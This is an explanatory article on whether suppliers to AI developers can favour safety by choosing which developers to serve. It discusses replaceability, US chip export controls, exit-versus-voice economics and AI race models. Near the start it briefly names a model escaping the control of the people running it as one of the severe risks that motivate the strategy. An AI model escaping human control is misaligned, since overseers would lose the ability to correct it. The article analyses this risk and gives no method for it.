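# Choosing which AI developers to supply as a way to favour safety over capabilities

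## What it means to steer AI development by choosing customers

Companies that train general-purpose AI models (developers) buy much of what they need from other organisations (suppliers), including rented computing power, data written or labelled by people, tests of their models and recruitment services. A supplier practises customer selection when it decides which developers to serve based on the expected effect on the risks of AI.

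Some AI developers seem to take more care than their rivals over severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the people running it. If a supplier serves only the careful developers, or serves the others on stricter terms, the careful ones should gain an advantage. Safety should then advance faster relative to capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, whatever anyone uses them for. A supplier can try this alone, without a law or a treaty.

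Hardly anyone has written about this strategy under its own name, and nobody appears to have measured its effect. A related debate concerns the products themselves, to which choosing customers adds the question of who gets them. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a member of Coordinal Research, a start-up that works on automating safety research, asks which products would do net harm no matter what, and suggests training environments and tests of automated AI research as possibilities.

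### One supplier, three decisions

Fellgate is an invented company whose twenty engineers build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts and software scores. RL, which is training by trial, error and reward, then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fellgate's founders worry about severe risks from AI and want their sales to reduce those risks. Two developers, Alder and Cinder, want to buy from them. Alder employs a large safety team and has published the conditions under which it would stop training a model, while Cinder has published no such conditions.

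The founders have to decide what to sell. Their engineers could build a simulated software company in which a model practises long programming jobs, or tasks that reward a model for finding faults another model has planted in code. The simulator is a capabilities product. The fault-finding tasks look more like safety work, but they also teach the model something about programming, and critics often accuse safety work of advancing capabilities in this way.

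The founders also have to decide whom to sell each product to. Refusing to sell Cinder the programming simulator might slow Cinder down, but refusing to sell it the fault-finding tasks might leave its models about as capable as before and less well checked, which is the opposite of what the founders want. Refusal therefore makes most sense for products that add capability, while it may be better to sell a pure safety product to everyone.

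Fellgate can also attach conditions to its sales. It could give Alder a year's exclusive use, charge Cinder more, require customers to publish what they learn, or reserve the right to stop deliveries if a developer drops its safety commitments. Each condition means accepting a lower price, losing a deal or spending time on checks. Even if Fellgate refuses nobody, it still has to decide who comes first, because with twenty engineers it has a waiting list.

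### What suppliers provide

Fellgate's trade is one of several. The main kinds of supplier are these:

- Chip makers and cloud companies provide computing power: the processors, or hours on them, that a developer needs to train and run models.
- Data companies provide human-made data, for which they recruit people to write, rate and correct examples.
- Builders of RL environments provide scored practice tasks.
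- Evaluation organisations provide tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Makers of interpretability tools provide software for examining the workings inside a model.
- Recruiters and training programmes provide people.

The market for RL environments is the clearest example of a trade that exists to supply a few large developers. *Don't build an RL environment startup* describes many new companies selling to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (those that train the most capable models), with Amazon and Meta close behind as buyers.

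Evaluations and interpretability attract founders who want safety work to pay for itself. *The case for AGI safety products* recommends both, along with tools for monitoring and controlling AI agents. It also sets the demanding requirement that improving the product for the customer should make frontier AI safer. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* adds environments for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. BlueDot's commercial argument is that executives who would never assess safety research do know how to approve a purchase.

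In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic asks how a recruiter can weigh the chance that an applicant will restrain a developer against the skilled engineers the same recruiter has sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to scale up their systems. The objection depends on those engineers being better than the people who would otherwise have taken the jobs.

### The parent idea

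Customer selection comes from the idea of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because bans are imperfect. He argued that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

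One remark in that text comes close to the idea of choosing by customer. Bostrom wrote that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. In that case it is an advantage, because it widens the responsible side's lead. The same argument, applied to companies instead of countries, is the case for selling Alder the programming simulator. Bostrom did not draw that conclusion, and identifying which parties are responsible is much harder than his phrase suggests.

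Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, widened the idea to differential intellectual progress. According to an explainer for the research group Convergence Analysis, they argued that a good outcome from advanced AI depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. They wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety to outpace progress on capabilities. The explainer proposes a broader category, differential progress, which includes political and social change. Customer selection fits that category best, because much of what separates a careful developer from a careless one is institutional, such as who can halt a launch and what the company has promised in public.

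The most systematic treatment, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Co-author Anders Sandberg defines each in a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. He describes a safety technology as one that modifies the risky technology itself, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons from the 1960s. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing its source, as seat belts and airbags do for cars. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

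Interpretability tools and many evaluations fit the safety category, but computing power and general programming simulators fit none of the three categories. Neither reduces risk by itself, so any benefit depends on who uses it. Customer selection therefore sorts the users of technologies, whereas the broader approach it comes from sorts the technologies themselves.

Sandbrink and colleagues find that it is sometimes possible both to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, as the approach requires. They call it one lens among others, not a replacement for wider governance. Sandberg adds that it works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. This is a problem for applying it to AI, which is a general-purpose technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about the purely defensive route because the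 defences would have to hold in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction.

### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

An obvious objection is that delay is futile. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states the idea behind this objection as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop. Neglecting a field only delays the capabilities it would provide, because eventually someone finds an indirect route or general advances make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false, since some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or nobody might ever develop some feasible technology.

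In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which a forum summary called *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom argued that even if the conjecture is true, it still matters when a technology is developed, "by whom, and in what context". He also noticed that researchers who call funding cuts futile almost never call funding increases futile, though the argument would apply equally to both. One explanation he offered is that a technology may bring its inventor a small benefit and everyone together a larger harm, and an inventor who believes the harm will happen regardless may as well take the benefit.

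A supplier can reason in the same way that if it doesn't sell to Cinder, somebody else will. Let p be the share of the harm that a refusal prevents. Refusing is worthwhile for a public-spirited supplier when pH is greater than B. If p = 0, the futility argument holds however large H is. But if H is a thousand times B, a refusal that prevents just 0.2% of the harm is worthwhile. The completion conjecture does not determine p, because a harm that comes later, after people have prepared for it, may be smaller.

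History gives some reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes more generally that a world that discovered every technology at once would be safe, and that danger comes only from discovering them in certain orders. This assumption is generous, because it rules out any technology that has no antidote.

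A year of safety work can also achieve more before a technology spreads than afterwards. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of how quickly to expand a technology that may prove harmful. In the model, the technology can switch from a bad state to a good one at a rate that depends on time and on the scale of its use. The rate falls, or at best stays level, as use grows, because harms at large scale are harder to fix.

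Slower AI development is not necessarily safer. In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) estimated the tradeoff using a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points coming from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make those other dangers negligible. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner removes about 0.16 points of other risk, but it also means one less year of research on reducing the risk from AI. If twenty more years of research would halve that risk, losing a year adds 0.125 points, so speeding up slightly reduces total risk. If fifteen years would be enough, losing a year adds 0.167 points, so speeding up slightly increases it. Beckstead had little confidence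 in the survey and concluded that the net effect was unclear.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is more supportive of delaying AI, arguing that AI is probably the largest single existential risk. But if alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) has diminishing returns, another year of waiting will eventually add more danger from other technologies than it removes from AI.

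The overall speed of AI is a poor guide to what a supplier should do. Beckstead acknowledged that his model omits several factors, including which country or organisation obtains advanced capabilities first. A post on the blog Cold Takes argues that this matters because cautious actors can take their time over alignment research if they collectively hold more powerful AI than incautious ones. The post also warns that an incautious actor could undo this advantage by stealing a cautious actor's model and rushing ahead with it.

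### The five claims behind the strategy

Customer selection applies Bostrom's "by whom" to ordinary commerce. It needs five claims, which the following sections test:

1. Refusal withholds something. The refused developer ends up with less, or gets it later or at a higher price, than if the supplier had sold to it.
2. The favoured developer uses what it gets more safely than the refused one would have.
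3. The product helps safety more than it helps capabilities.
4. The supplier can tell careful developers from careless ones.
5. The supplier keeps to its policy when doing so costs it money.

If each of the five claims independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about a third. That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because the strategy has two routes to its goal and can still work if one fails. If rival suppliers fill every order that Fellgate declines, refusing Cinder achieves nothing, but Alder may still gain from good service. Sandberg explains why helping is the more reliable route. Holding back a risky technology requires almost everyone to agree, which gets harder as the number of actors grows, whereas a protective technology needs only one willing backer.

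The third claim can also be dropped. A product that mainly advances capabilities might still favour safety if sold to the right customer, as in Bostrom's remark about responsible countries, but this depends on the customer being as careful as the supplier believes. If Fellgate has mistaken Cinder for the careful developer, it does harm both by selling Cinder the simulator and by refusing to sell one to Alder.

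## What happens when a supplier turns a developer away

The first of the five claims is that a refused developer ends up with less. Suppose Fellgate declines to sell Cinder the programming simulator. Cinder still wants its models to practise long programming jobs. It can train them on the tasks it already has, take its own engineers off other work to build a simulator, or buy one from a rival of Fellgate's. Cinder will pick the best of these options, so how much the refusal sets Cinder back depends on how good that option is.

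### Measuring the effect of a refusal

Let v be what the supplier would have contributed, and v′ what the next-best source contributes instead. Refusal then sets the developer back by v − v′. To use invented figures, suppose Fellgate's simulator would save Cinder 10 days of work and a rival's would save it 8. Fellgate's refusal would set Cinder back 2 days. Founders who count all 10 days as their effect overstate it fivefold.

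Replaceability in this example is v′/v, or 80 percent. If harm rises in proportion to the days saved, the other 20 percent is p in the futility argument, the share of the harm that a refusal prevents. This share applies only to whatever harm follows from one developer working ten days faster.

The figure for v′ has to account for what Cinder gives up to get the substitute. If Cinder builds its own simulator, the engineers who build it can't work on other things. If the rival charges more than Fellgate would have, Cinder has less to spend elsewhere. The rival may also have a full order book, in which case serving Cinder delays another customer. If that customer is more careful than Cinder, Fellgate's refusal has hurt a company it would rather favour.

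Refusal has more effect when the input is scarce, because rivals have already promised their stock to others, and when few companies sell it. Long lead times have a similar effect, since a substitute that takes two years to arrive contributes nothing this year, however good it is. Coordination between suppliers can matter most of all. Suppose Cinder's own engineers could build something that saves 3 days:

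| Who refuses Cinder | Where Cinder turns | Days saved | Cost to Cinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fellgate | 10 | 0 |
| Fellgate only | The rival | 8 | 2 |
| The rival only | Fellgate | 10 | 0 |
| Both | Its own engineers | 3 | 7 |

The rival's refusal achieves nothing alone, because Cinder was going to buy from Fellgate anyway. If Fellgate also refuses, Cinder's delay rises from the 2 days Fellgate's refusal would cause alone to 7. But Fellgate's refusal also gives the rival a reason to sell, because it can now charge Cinder for the 5 days its simulator would save over Cinder's own. Each supplier that joins a refusal therefore raises the reward for breaking it. An agreement between competitors not to serve a customer may also break competition law.

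### How replaceable is a seller of RL environments?

Nobody appears to have measured v′ for any RL environment, but two descriptions of the market give some idea of it. Barber and Denain interviewed nine people and got written replies from nine more for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The 18 worked at environment start-ups, frontier developers and newer AI companies. The sample is small and the sources are anonymous, but better evidence is probably hard to get because the industry is secretive.

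Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe four kinds of environment builder. Specialised start-ups make only environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-written data, now sell environments too. Developers have in-house teams. Companies that make ordinary business software are natural partners for building environments around their own products. They count more than 35 companies founded to sell environments. Nearly all are at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so Fellgate is fairly typical.

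With 35 sellers in the market, a developer turned away by one can probably buy the simpler products from another. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Complex products cost more and are harder to replace. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of an office program such as Slack costs around $300,000. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000.

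There is less competition than the number of suppliers would imply, because many of them sell poor work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there are many useless environments, often buggy copies of websites. Several interviewees said that the hard part of the business is producing more tasks without lowering quality, and one founder said this was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. The best suppliers may therefore have little spare capacity for a customer that Fellgate has turned away.

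A developer that buys a bad substitute can also lose more than the purchase price. Mechanize, which sells environments and so has a commercial interest in the estimate, puts a developer's spending on computing power at about $2,400 for each task it trains on. If the model learns nothing from a cheap task, or is rewarded for cheating on it, the developer loses that money too.

Price alone is unlikely to stop a developer that a supplier has turned away. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A company with this much money can outbid others for a scarce environment or hire people to build a similar one.

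Developers are building more of their training tasks themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house saves developers the supplier's margin and keeps their training plans secret, and for tasks in AI research their own staff are the experts. Kourabi and Patel describe how much of the work software can do for ordinary programming tasks. The public project SWE-rebench started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, kept those with usable tests, and ended with 21,336 working tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

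Large buyers also protect themselves against losing any one seller by using several. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many vendors so that the product becomes a commodity. Having many vendors gives buyers power over small suppliers.

A supplier can withhold a product from one developer and still be paid by selling it exclusively to another. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A seller who could otherwise have served four or five customers needs to charge about that much just to replace the lost sales, so the premium would exist even if rivals could easily buy something similar. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how much rivals are hurt by going without the product.

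The effect also depends on timing, because developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models. If Fellgate has already delivered the simulator, cutting Cinder off takes away only updates and new tasks. A company that rents out computing power has more leverage, because a developer needs the processors every day.

One claim by Kourabi and Patel suggests that a refusal could have a larger effect. They believe, though they give no measurements, that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments played a huge part in improving those companies' models. They also report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local competitors. If both claims are right, a refusal by Surge would matter a good deal now but less each year.

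### When Scale AI's customers left

In June 2025 Scale AI, then the leading training-data company, sold 49 percent of itself to Meta for $14.3 billion, and its chief executive left to run Meta's new AI unit. Scale's other customers worried that Meta would learn what data they were buying, so they had to find other suppliers quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to cut ties.

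Rival vendors took up the business within days. The head of Handshake said demand for its services "tripled overnight", and the head of Turing said his company added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Several Scale employees signed with two competing firms in the same week. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, several developers had mostly stopped using Scale.

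This suggests that even very large human data vendors are highly replaceable, because a data company mostly sells other people's work, which it organises and checks. Both the experts and the managers can move to a competitor. If one company refuses a developer, the developer loses that company's organisation but can still get the labour elsewhere.

The case is limited evidence. The figures come from competitors who were advertising for the business, and "potential contracts" may never become work. More importantly, the customers chose to leave, presumably because they judged that they could manage without the vendor or that protecting their secrets was worth the disruption. A developer that a supplier drops without warning has made no such judgement and may be in a worse position. No one has published an estimate of whether the switch delayed any models.

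### Export controls, the largest test

Refusing to supply a developer should work best with computing power, because it is scarce, few companies design the leading chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls amount to a coordinated refusal that legally binds every American seller and punishes violators. No private supplier can do as much, so the controls' results overstate what Fellgate could achieve.

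China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's domestic alternatives are weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026.

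Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites a lower estimate for smuggling from a Washington think-tank, which attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling and nearly a quarter to renting processors in other countries. By that estimate, China got over two-fifths of its supply by bypassing the ban on direct sales.

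The United States restricted renting in November 2026. Under a rule that took effect on the 19th, overseas data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The early reactions follow the same three paths as Cinder's. Some developers expect to go without for a while. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Alibaba will train more of its models on chips designed by its own subsidiary. Moonshot has looked for processors to rent in Europe, and a consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

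#### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of the gap mostly fall between six and eight months. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months on its index of general capabilities, with a range of four to 14, using models released from 2023 to December 2025. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Late in the year, Hindustan Times put the usual gap at around six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said it could be as much as nine.

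Gaps can be wider on particular skills. In July, the British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it performed well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models lagging, while many people in Washington still talk as if China were about to win.

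"Eight months behind" usually means that the leaders reached the developer's current level eight months ago. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that this differs from how long the developer will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast. For a developer that has just lost its processors, catching up could take much longer than eight months.

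#### Why the controls cannot take all the credit

The controls' effect on the lag can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the controls did, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

Lack of money may also explain why Chinese developers have fewer chips. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress that export controls and limited capital together hold back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even in a free market, they would have bought fewer chips than their American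 rivals.

Chinese policy has added to the shortage. The US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's less advanced chips, but the Chinese government in effect blocked imports to push companies towards domestic hardware. Anthropic supports the export controls and competes with the companies they restrict, but it attributes the American lead in computing power to innovation as well as to the controls.

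The lag may understate what strict controls could do, because smuggling and rented processors weakened the actual controls for years. Chinese developers also made up some of the difference by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation. Moonshot denies that its progress came from distillation.

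Blocking distillation is also a private refusal, and it may be better evidence for Fellgate than the chip controls are. Model outputs are an input to training, and a handful of companies produce the best ones. At least two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tried to withhold their outputs from certain developers. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's next flagship model was late. Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these safeguards were likely to have a nearer-term impact than the computing rule, because they affect the later stages of training for smaller releases. The claim about Z.ai rests on an anonymous source, and the companies acted to protect their products. Still, private firms withheld something with few substitutes, and this seems to have affected the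 developer they refused.

Better evidence may come in 2027. An analyst told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down more than the others, that will be some evidence of the rule's effect, although Alibaba's large stockpile of chips and plentiful money will make the comparison less clear.

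### Leaving or staying

A supplier that dislikes how a developer behaves can leave, or it can stay and argue. Economists call these exit and voice. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares them in a mathematical model of polluting companies.

Each company in the model is clean or dirty. A dirty company does harm h to the world, and can become clean by paying a fixed cost δ. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society when h is greater than δ. Investors and consumers give some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the welfare of other people. They choose based on consequences, so nobody boycotts merely to avoid being associated with harm. Managers maximise the market value of their company. Everyone knows which companies are dirty and how much harm they do, and people who announce a boycott keep to it.

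Voice means a binding shareholder vote. An investor who owns a tiny share of many companies bears only a tiny share of δ, the cost of cleaning up, and weighs it against a large benefit to everyone. Anyone who cares about others even slightly (λ above zero) therefore votes for cleaning up whenever it is worthwhile. If most investors are like this, voting produces the best outcome for society.

Exit works less well because selfish people buy what responsible people shun. Let μ be the share of investors who sell their dirty shares, or of consumers who stop buying dirty goods. The share of companies that become clean is then

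μ − μ(1 − μ)k,

where k is the cost of cleaning up relative to the number of companies and to how steeply prices fall when buyers leave. If k is 0.5 and a fifth of consumers join a boycott, 12 percent of companies clean up. If k is 1.5, the same boycott changes nothing, because other customers absorb the goods at a small discount.

Exit also depends on people wanting to join it. If even the most responsible person values a company's clean-up at less than three quarters of its cost, the only stable outcome is that nobody leaves. Broccardo and colleagues compare voting with exit using the example of a chemical that DuPont released into the Ohio River in the 1980s. Incinerating it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would vote for incineration if willing to give up 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million.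 Exit would have a chance only if some investors were willing to give up 19 cents for a gain of less than five dollars.

Exit does better than voting in one case, when most investors are purely selfish, because voting then achieves nothing and exit may achieve something. But exit can also do damage, since people may find it worth joining a boycott that makes companies spend more on cleaning up pollution than the harm from it justifies.

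#### Where a supplier differs

A supplier has no vote, so Fellgate's voice would consist of advice, complaints and contract terms. Broccardo and colleagues' case for voice depends on shareholders being able to bind the company, and they acknowledge that this fails where a company is privately held or one person controls the votes, as is the case at several frontier developers. They mention that workers and customers can complain, but leave this kind of voice out of their model. Their strongest result in favour of staying therefore doesn't carry over to suppliers.

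Some of their pessimism about leaving doesn't apply to suppliers either. Every company in the model produces the same amount whether it is clean or dirty, so a boycott can make a company clean but can't slow it down. Slowing Cinder down is a large part of what Fellgate wants. Each investor or consumer in the model is also too small to affect prices, whereas a company that supplies something scarce may be one of only three suppliers.

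The closest case they discuss is a boycott by workers, which they argue is more likely to succeed than a consumer boycott when skilled workers are harder to replace than customers. They also consider an employer with no competitors for its workers, which must either clean up or hire from a smaller pool. If enough workers hold out, the employer cleans up and the workers lose nothing. AI development is somewhat similar, since there are few buyers and few people can build the best environments. But a lone company with twenty engineers is more like a single worker than a union, so its refusal may not be enough to change a developer's behaviour.

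By the formula at the start of this section, if Fellgate stays with Cinder, Cinder gets v − v′ more than it otherwise would. Cinder would lose the same amount if Fellgate left, so v − v′ also limits how hard Fellgate can bargain. If Fellgate is easy to replace, this difference is small. Staying then does little harm, which might lead a founder to stay and argue, but Fellgate has little power whether it stays or leaves. If Fellgate is hard to replace, it can threaten to leave, and may get more from the threat than from leaving.

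A threat to turn a developer away works only if the developer believes it. Broccardo and colleagues point out that investors who sell their shares in dirty companies will be tempted to buy them back once the companies have cleaned up, and that the boycott fails from the start if managers expect this. They argue that large organisations find it easier to commit because outsiders can check what they do, and give the example of Unilever, which announced in 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year. Fellgate could publish its policy in the same way, but outsiders could check it only if they could find out who its customers are, and companies in this trade guard that information closely.

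### Signals and norms

Defenders of refusal can reply that this analysis counts only the lost days. Employees, journalists and other suppliers also learn from a refusal that somebody who knows the developer well thinks it careless. If other suppliers follow, turning away careless developers may become normal, and developers may improve their conduct to avoid being refused. On this view, a refusal can be worthwhile even if v′ equals v.

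Broccardo and colleagues concede much of this. They say the biggest limitation of their model is that it treats people's concern for others as fixed. A shareholder vote makes the news twice at most, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, but an exit campaign makes the news each time a well-known participant joins. Such a campaign can put pressure even on people who don't care about the cause. They add that how well a campaign spreads doesn't necessarily depend on whether its aim is good.

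Evidence from other industries gives the signalling argument some support. Divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no measurable effect on the share prices of South African companies, according to a 1999 study that Broccardo and colleagues cite. Consumer boycotts have a better record. In a study of 90 American boycotts, 24 at least partly achieved what their organisers wanted, and later research suggests that successful boycotts work mostly by damaging the target's reputation in the media rather than its sales. However, the boycott evidence concerns companies that sell to the public and boycotts that the public heard about. It may not apply if Fellgate turns Cinder down quietly, because Cinder may assume that Fellgate is too busy to supply it.

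There is very little evidence about refusals by AI suppliers. Nobody appears to have documented one made on safety grounds that led the developer to change its practices or other suppliers to follow. The departures from Scale AI show that companies in this market can act together quickly once a few have done so publicly, but those companies left to protect their secrets, and each had reason to leave whatever the others did. A norm of refusing careless developers would require suppliers to give up revenue for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

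A refusal may also have the unintended effect of convincing a developer never to depend on another supplier. Chinese officials and companies responded to US chip controls by putting more effort into making their own chips, and even turned away American chips that the US government was willing to let them buy. A developer that reacted in the same way would bring the work in-house, where no supplier has any say over how it is done.

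## What happens when a supplier strengthens a safety-focused developer

If refusing to supply Cinder achieves little, any benefit from choosing customers must come mainly from supplying Alder. Selling Alder the programming simulator makes Alder's models more capable. Whether that lowers risk depends on how Alder uses the advantage and how Cinder responds.

### The case for a careful leader

The main argument for helping Alder is that a lead would give it time for safety work. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend some of those months testing a model and fixing the problems it finds, and still launch first, whereas a developer with no lead would fall behind if it did the same.

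A safety-focused developer that leads the market may also set standards for the others. If Alder publishes the conditions under which it would stop training and still sells the best models, its competitors will find it harder to argue that a developer can't adopt such conditions and stay competitive. Engineers who want to work on the most capable models can also do so at a careful company.

Lawmakers are also likely to listen to the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that regulation should start with transparency laws covering every frontier developer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can respond. In September 2026 he called for developers to slow capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch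 up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

The head of a company far behind the frontier would probably have got less attention, though nobody can test that. Expressing support also commits a company to little. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop. Critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect incumbents, and rules the leading company helped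 write would be especially open to that criticism.

### A better leader or a closer race

A simple formula shows what the case for Alder has to overcome. Let p now stand for the chance that the careful developer is in the lead when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if it leads, and b the risk if a rival does. Then

risk = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose the risk is 0.10 if Alder leads (a) and 0.20 if Cinder leads (b). If Alder has a 40 percent chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.160. If help from suppliers raises that chance to 45 percent, the risk falls to 0.155. But Cinder may see Alder catching up and hurry, and Alder may hurry in turn. If the closer race adds 0.01 to both a and b, the overall risk becomes 0.165. The help has then increased the overall risk, even though Alder is more likely to lead than before and is still much safer than Cinder.

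The benefit of the help is the rise in p multiplied by b − a, or 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If both risks rise by more than half a percentage point, the increase outweighs this benefit. If Alder were only slightly more careful than Cinder, with b at 0.12, the benefit would shrink to 0.001. The help can raise the overall risk even if Alder never lowers its standards. If only Cinder lowers its standards and b rises to 0.21, the overall risk is 0.1605, slightly higher than without the help.

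These figures are for a race in which Alder starts behind. If Alder is already ahead, help widens the gap, which may let Alder relax and reduce a. So the same sale could make the race closer or less close, depending on who is ahead.

A single supplier can probably move p only slightly. In Gan's model of three competing developers, a developer level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning the commercial prize, and a one-year head start raises this to 55 percent. The 10 days that Fellgate's simulator saves would therefore raise Alder's chance by about half a percentage point. If Alder could have bought the rival's simulator instead, Fellgate's own contribution is only 2 of those days, and the rise is about a tenth of a point. With a and b as above, that rise lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one hundredth of a percentage point. Gan set the value of a head start to make the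 model's developers race at an assumed speed, rather than estimating it from data. A small advantage should also disturb the race less, so we can't tell from the small size of Fellgate's contribution whether it helps or harms.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why a closer race might raise the risk of disaster, whichever team wins. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

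Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so if μ is large, skimping on safety gains a team very little. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

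The effect of a lead is easiest to see when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the strongest team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6 and leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 allows safety of only 0.2 and leaves an 80 percent chance.

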